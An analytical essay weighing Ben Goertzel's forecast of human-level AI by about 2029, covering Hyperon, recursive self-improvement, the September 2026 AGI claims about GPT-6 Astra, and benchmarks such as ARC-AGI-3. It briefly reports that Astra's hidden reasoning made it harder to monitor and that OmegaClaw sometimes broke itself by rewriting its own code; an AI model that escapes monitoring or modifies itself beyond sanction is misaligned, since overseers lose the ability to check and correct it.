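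Novella found the Hyperon argument the most compelling because it concerns specific developments. He thought linking 20 or so narrow systems, each handling one part of cognition, was viable, since the brain works in much the same way. But nobody knows whether the result would be an AGI or "just be a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel". He guessed that AGI would take 20 to 30 years. He also called the remark about a quantum computer "a pretty damning admission".

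Goertzel's best reply to the first point is that his forecast requires computing to keep improving for a few more years, not a law about all technology, and computing has a long record of improvement. Novella asks for detailed analysis of individual technologies, and a curve fitted to computing data is at least a start. The airliner comparison is also weaker than it looks because, as Goertzel argued in the debate, physics allows many orders of magnitude more information processing than a brain performs, so no known physical limit lies just above the human level. As for the quantum computer, someone who admits a small chance of being badly wrong can still have good reasons for a central estimate.

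Only a working system could resolve the doubt about Hyperon, and until there is one, an estimate of decades is not unusual. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. That definition is demanding, and it differs from Goertzel's informal standard, which is the ability to generalise beyond one's training about as well as people do. A system could meet one of these standards years before the other.

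### From AGI to superintelligence

Goertzel told Shapira that AI would become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of reaching human-level AGI, and "way superhuman" one or two years after that. His reason is that a human-level AGI could read its own source code, inspect its whole memory, and run altered copies of itself to see which work better.

Goertzel expects the first gains from software. Engineers have not optimised today's programs very thoroughly, so an AGI that rewrote its own code might use the same hardware 10 to 100 times more efficiently. Meanwhile, it would adjust existing chip factories to make chips better suited to AGI, which might bring another factor of about 100 after a year or two. New kinds of hardware could follow. He allows months instead of a week only because a sensible AGI would be careful about modifying its own mind. His team already has OmegaClaw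 test changes on a clone of itself first.

Kurzweil predicted massively superhuman AI in 2045, about 16 years after human-level AI. Goertzel thinks Kurzweil underestimated how much AGI would speed up its own development. According to Felton, Goertzel said in Panama that a single computer would match the computing power of all human society 10 to 15 years after it matched one brain. Going from one brain to eight billion takes about 33 doublings. Even over 15 years, computing power would have to double every five and a half months, compared with roughly every two years under Moore's law.

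Making a program more efficient also doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent. A program that runs 100 times faster may go on making the same mistakes. By Goertzel's own figure, LLMs improve twofold for every tenfold increase in compute, so a 100-fold increase would improve them only fourfold. He could reply that a better architecture would make better use of the extra power, but this is again a claim about software that does not exist yet. Novella adds that hardware and the supply of training data would limit a self-improving system, however good its code.

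### The earlier forecasts

For about 25 years, Goertzel has expected human-level AI within a decade or so. His first company, Webmind Inc., was developing an engine intended to display "true human-level intelligence" and planned to finish it in mid-2002. In 2001, the company announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely. In 2006, he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". In early 2007, he suggested that AGI was quite possible by 2020 with concerted funding, or within five years through his Novamente project "if we got enough funding and everything went right".

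When Shapira suggested that he had been about a decade early, Goertzel answered that he had given talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and that humanity had not tried. He had already attached this condition by 2009, when The New Atlantis noted it in a report on another of his talks. In 2007, he had only three people working full time on Novamente. But according to the same 2009 report, he also said, perhaps as a joke, that seven of the ten years were left. If the ten years start only when the world makes an effort, all ten should still have been left.

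A forecast of this kind fails only if its condition is met and AGI does not follow. Because "really, really try" has no threshold, Goertzel could explain any failure to reach AGI by saying that people had not tried hard enough, and nobody could prove otherwise.

He has since given up much of that freedom. He told Shapira that humanity is now really trying, with trillion-dollar companies pursuing AGI, and he dated the change to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. Ten years from then is late 2032, and his current range also ends in 2032. If AGI has not arrived by then, he will not be able to blame a lack of effort without contradicting what he said in 2026.

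This defence is in tension with his use of Kurzweil. If effort can move the date by a decade, it is odd that a curve drawn in 2005 should give the right year. Goertzel argues that Kurzweil's data already reflected how slowly people invest in a technology before it has proved itself. That is coherent, but it makes the curve a forecast of investors' behaviour as well as of progress in computing.

His dates have become steadier with time. In 2018 he said human-level AI was less than ten years away, which meant by 2028, and eight years later his central estimate is about a year beyond that. (He also named 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, as a joke.) If he had kept predicting it ten years ahead, his date would now be 2036. This steadiness doesn't show that the forecast is accurate, but it does mean that, unlike the one from 2006, it is approaching a date when people can check it.

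### Goertzel's financial interest

Goertzel also benefits if people believe his forecast. The ASI Alliance's token had a market value of $541 million at the time of the debate, and part of its appeal is the prospect that AGI is near. SingularityNET pays developers from a reserve of tokens. The 12-to-18-month estimate comes from a post seeking partners and capital for OpenBGI, an organisation he is forming to develop and sell AGI technology.

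Goertzel held similar views long before the tokens existed, so they cannot be the source of his forecast. His financial interest in them is a reason to give less weight to his unsupported claims, especially about Hyperon's progress, because outsiders have few measurements to check. It doesn't affect whether Kurzweil's curve is right or whether the missing software is only a matter of engineering.

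## Has the forecast come true, and does it depend on Hyperon?

AGI could arrive by 2029 without Hyperon, and Goertzel accepts this. He told Shapira that either scaling up LLMs or integrating many methods would fit Kurzweil's forecast. In September 2026 two leading figures in the industry announced that a system built on an LLM was already AGI. Nobody has shown that it meets the more demanding definitions, though AI is improving quickly. The evidence that Hyperon will be the system that reaches AGI is much weaker.

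### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He was a little more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

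Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and has 400,000 more coming. Both men therefore have a commercial interest in the claim, as Goertzel has in his.

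The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he was very confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

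Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports a different objection from economists, that markets aren't behaving as if explosive growth were close. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push up real interest rates. But this is evidence about growth more than about AI's abilities. A system might match people at most tasks years before companies reorganised to use it, and investors can be wrong.

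The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, replied on 10 September. It pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It then compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

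The AGI Society also considered the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI disclosed a proof within days of these statements. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The society warned against crediting Astra with the combined work of several systems. The existence of a stronger model than Astra matters more for Goertzel's forecast, because his date is for the first human-level AGI anywhere, released or not.

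Goertzel does not appear to have given a verdict on Astra under his own name. The closest is his 2025 opinion of GPT-5 Pro, an earlier and much weaker OpenAI model, in TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*. He called it "a remarkable technical achievement" and found it useful for formatting research papers, but did not think it was close to AGI.

### What would count as AGI?

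Goertzel's old definition of general intelligence, achieving complex goals in complex environments, has no pass mark. In the debate with Shapira he mentioned a formal relative of it by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments:

score = Σ w(e) × V(e)

Here V(e) is the reward the agent can expect in environment e, and w(e) is how much that environment counts. The choice of weights can change the result. As an invented example, suppose a person scores 0.6 in every environment, while a model scores 0.95 on mathematics and software and 0.1 on housework and long projects. The model averages 0.525 if the two groups count equally, which is below the person's score, but 0.695 if mathematics and software count for 70%, which is above it. We would therefore have to choose the weights before we could say whether Astra is human-level on this definition.

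Practical tests avoid the problem by naming a task. The Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains one of them, the coffee test. Goertzel himself proposed another, the robot student test.

| Standard | What a system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Converse so that people can't tell it from a human | Evidence from GPT models before Astra |
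| Human-like learning | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently | Achieved in simple games |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid for | Mixed scores on computer tasks |
| Robot student test | Attend university alongside people and earn a degree | No known trial of Astra |
| Coffee test | Enter a stranger's home and make coffee | No known trial of Astra |

The simple games in the second row are the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. This test comes closest to Goertzel's informal standard of generalising beyond one's training about as well as people do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March, less than six months before Astra. At that time, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored under 1%.

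ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the definition in the table, learning any skill as efficiently as a human, and measures efficiency by the number of moves. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it was much more expensive than the human testers. The whole run cost about $17,000, while ARC Prize paid testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

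Astra's score also depends heavily on the setup. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where only the notes a model writes carry over between requests. It came close to a perfect score in the adapted setup, which also preserves its hidden reasoning. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to setups made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. That is a sensible rule, and by it the adapted score is a fair measure of the product. People also keep their train of thought between moves. However, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games on the standard setup. It does not call Astra an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most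 of life.

The evidence on paid work is less clear. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the claims about Astra have "serious flaws" when judged by the company's own definitions. Astra's test results only partly support her. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, according to figures collected by the AGI Society, so it still fails at a lot. But the score doesn't show whether a person would have done better, which is the comparison the charter's definition requires. Much paid work is also done away from a computer, and a computer-based test can't measure it.

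Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a test of ten tasks, and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence that a system is general. Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something more like superintelligence, and that critics keep changing the standard. The objection has some merit, but Huang's claim has the opposite fault, because it sets no standard and so can't be proven wrong. Goertzel could avoid both problems by naming the test he wants people to apply to his forecast.

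Goertzel's range runs to 2032, so the forecast is still open. It looks considerably more plausible than it did when he made it in Panama in 2024. One can reasonably say it has already come true if human-level AI requires only conversation and difficult mathematics, but not if it requires competence across ordinary jobs.

### What Goertzel thinks LLMs lack

In spring 2026, Goertzel thought LLMs would be a valuable part of an AGI but not its centre. He described them to Shapira as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that could plug into a system's main cognitive loop. Brockman takes the opposite view in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". Some of Goertzel's four criticisms of LLMs have held up better than others.

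Goertzel's argument is weakest on creativity. He said that LLMs recombine what people have fed them "in a shallow way", and that nobody in the industry was trying to fix this because there was enough money in automating uncreative work. But a proof of a famous open problem is not shallow recombination in any useful sense, and OpenAI was clearly trying to make LLMs more creative. Astra also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios. Goertzel could reply that mathematics is a special case, because software can check each attempt and discard the failures but cannot check a new style of music this way. That reply would support only a narrower claim, though, and even in the debate he had listed working out new physics theories among the things LLMs can do "in their own erratic way".

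Goertzel uses "grounding" to mean tying reasoning to observed reality, and he blames the lack of it for much of what LLMs make up. Grounding requires checking a model of the world against observation, and Astra did some of this in its games. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, it wrote a small program to navigate a maze, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what it saw. Still, a maze with fixed rules is much easier to observe correctly than a kitchen or a company.

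Memory matters as much as Goertzel said. On the standard setup, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level, including "none". This suggests that Astra's main difficulty on the standard setup was keeping track of what it had already worked out. But an ordinary engineering change fixed that, at least within a game. The games don't test the episodic memory Goertzel also wants, which would let an assistant remember what it did for someone last week and why.

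Goertzel's case is strongest on continual learning. He doubts that external memory stores can make up for weights that stay frozen after training. Brockman responded to much the same point in the Stratechery interview. He thinks it is a detail whether memories are in the weights or on a scratchpad, provided the system learns from its user and adapts. He added that simply writing things down had gone "unreasonably far".

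Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights frozen, so Brockman is right that a system can learn something new this way. It is less clear that notes can replace years of practice. A surgeon with a perfect diary of every operation would still have to find and read the right page, while a practised surgeon could act without looking anything up. No public result shows whether agents can build up that kind of skill over months of work.

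### Symbols without Hyperon

Goertzel pointed out in the debate that commercial agents already combine LLMs with other kinds of software. In mathematics, a proof checker gives the LLM the grounding it lacks, and a code interpreter does the same in programming. He cited the roughly 600,000 lines of accidentally released code behind Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and described that code as full of "neural-symbolic hackery". He takes this as evidence that scale is not enough, but he also thinks that attaching such tools to an LLM does not go far enough.

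Astra's notes give his general view further support. While playing, it invented a shorthand for the state of the game. The line `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, for example, records the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. The shorthand loosely resembles the stored facts in a MeTTa program. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for years, called the shorthand "extraordinarily vindicating" in a passage that the forum user gleem quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

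But Astra, a network trained in the usual way, had no Atomspace. It came up with a symbolic notation when it needed one and wrote it down as plain text. The episode therefore supports the idea that advanced AI needs symbols, but weakens the argument that it needs a special framework to hold them. Commercial agents that succeed with ordinary programming languages and text files likewise support Goertzel's general case for hybrid systems while reducing the need for Hyperon.

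OpenAI has also found that hand-made structure can hurt performance. Its staff had spent much of 2026 writing "skills", instructions that showed its models how to do things properly, and Brockman told Stratechery that a number of these now make Astra perform worse. The finding doesn't apply directly to Hyperon, because its designers want it to learn most of its knowledge, but it is a warning for any architecture in which people decide in advance how the parts of a mind should fit together.

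A better argument for Hyperon is that a symbolic memory people could read might provide some of the continuity behind GPT-6 Astra's best scores. Those scores came from the adapted setup, which preserves reasoning that is hidden even from ARC Prize. Axios reports that OpenAI has acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than it would like and called the decline serious. Astra's scores in the two setups differed by about 37 percentage points. If an LLM with Hyperon's memory closed a good part of that gap on the standard games, that would show Hyperon's value on a problem that the largest companies care about.

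SingularityNET does not appear in ARC Prize's published table for June to November 2026, which has dozens of entries, including some from small developers whose models scored under 1%. With scores that low already published, a low score for Hyperon would not be very embarrassing, and a good one would be the first public evidence that Hyperon adds something an LLM lacks.

### Can Goertzel's group get there first?

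Goertzel thinks his small team can reach human-level AI before the big companies do. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up everyone's AI research if he could, Goertzel said yes: "I think I can get there before these guys anyway." He argues that his field already has the necessary ideas, that his team has prototyped many of them, and that the big companies are busy improving products. A company rushing to release its next model has little incentive to replace the learning algorithm it uses. If continual learning needs a new algorithm, a small group that has worked on one for years might have a head start.

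Goertzel doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes instead that volunteers around the world will improve open code, as they did with Linux, and that people's phones and laptops will supply processing power. The comparison with Linux is weak. Its developers were writing their own version of a kind of operating system that already worked, and one programmer with a home computer could make a useful contribution, whereas nobody has a working AGI to imitate. Phones and laptops are poor substitutes for a data centre because large-scale training requires processors to exchange data constantly, and home internet connections are far too slow for that.

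Goertzel himself conceded the most damaging point to Shapira, that researchers probably need large numbers of machines even to run the experiments that would lead to better learning algorithms. He also said that his project needs "a lot more compute". A shortage of computing power would therefore slow his research long before he had an AGI to train, while OpenAI can test ideas on a scale he can't approach.

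OmegaClaw, Goertzel's most promising system, is still far from human-level AI. Goertzel said that it was "not an AGI yet" and sometimes misread what users wanted. It occasionally broke itself by rewriting its own code. It also still relies on an outside LLM for much of its work, although it is meant to show why LLMs should not be at the centre.

Even if his team finds the missing algorithm next year, someone else might build the first AGI. The code would be open source, so the companies with the most processors could copy the idea and train a system based on it at full scale within months. Goertzel would still have been right about what LLMs lack, and perhaps about 2029 as well.
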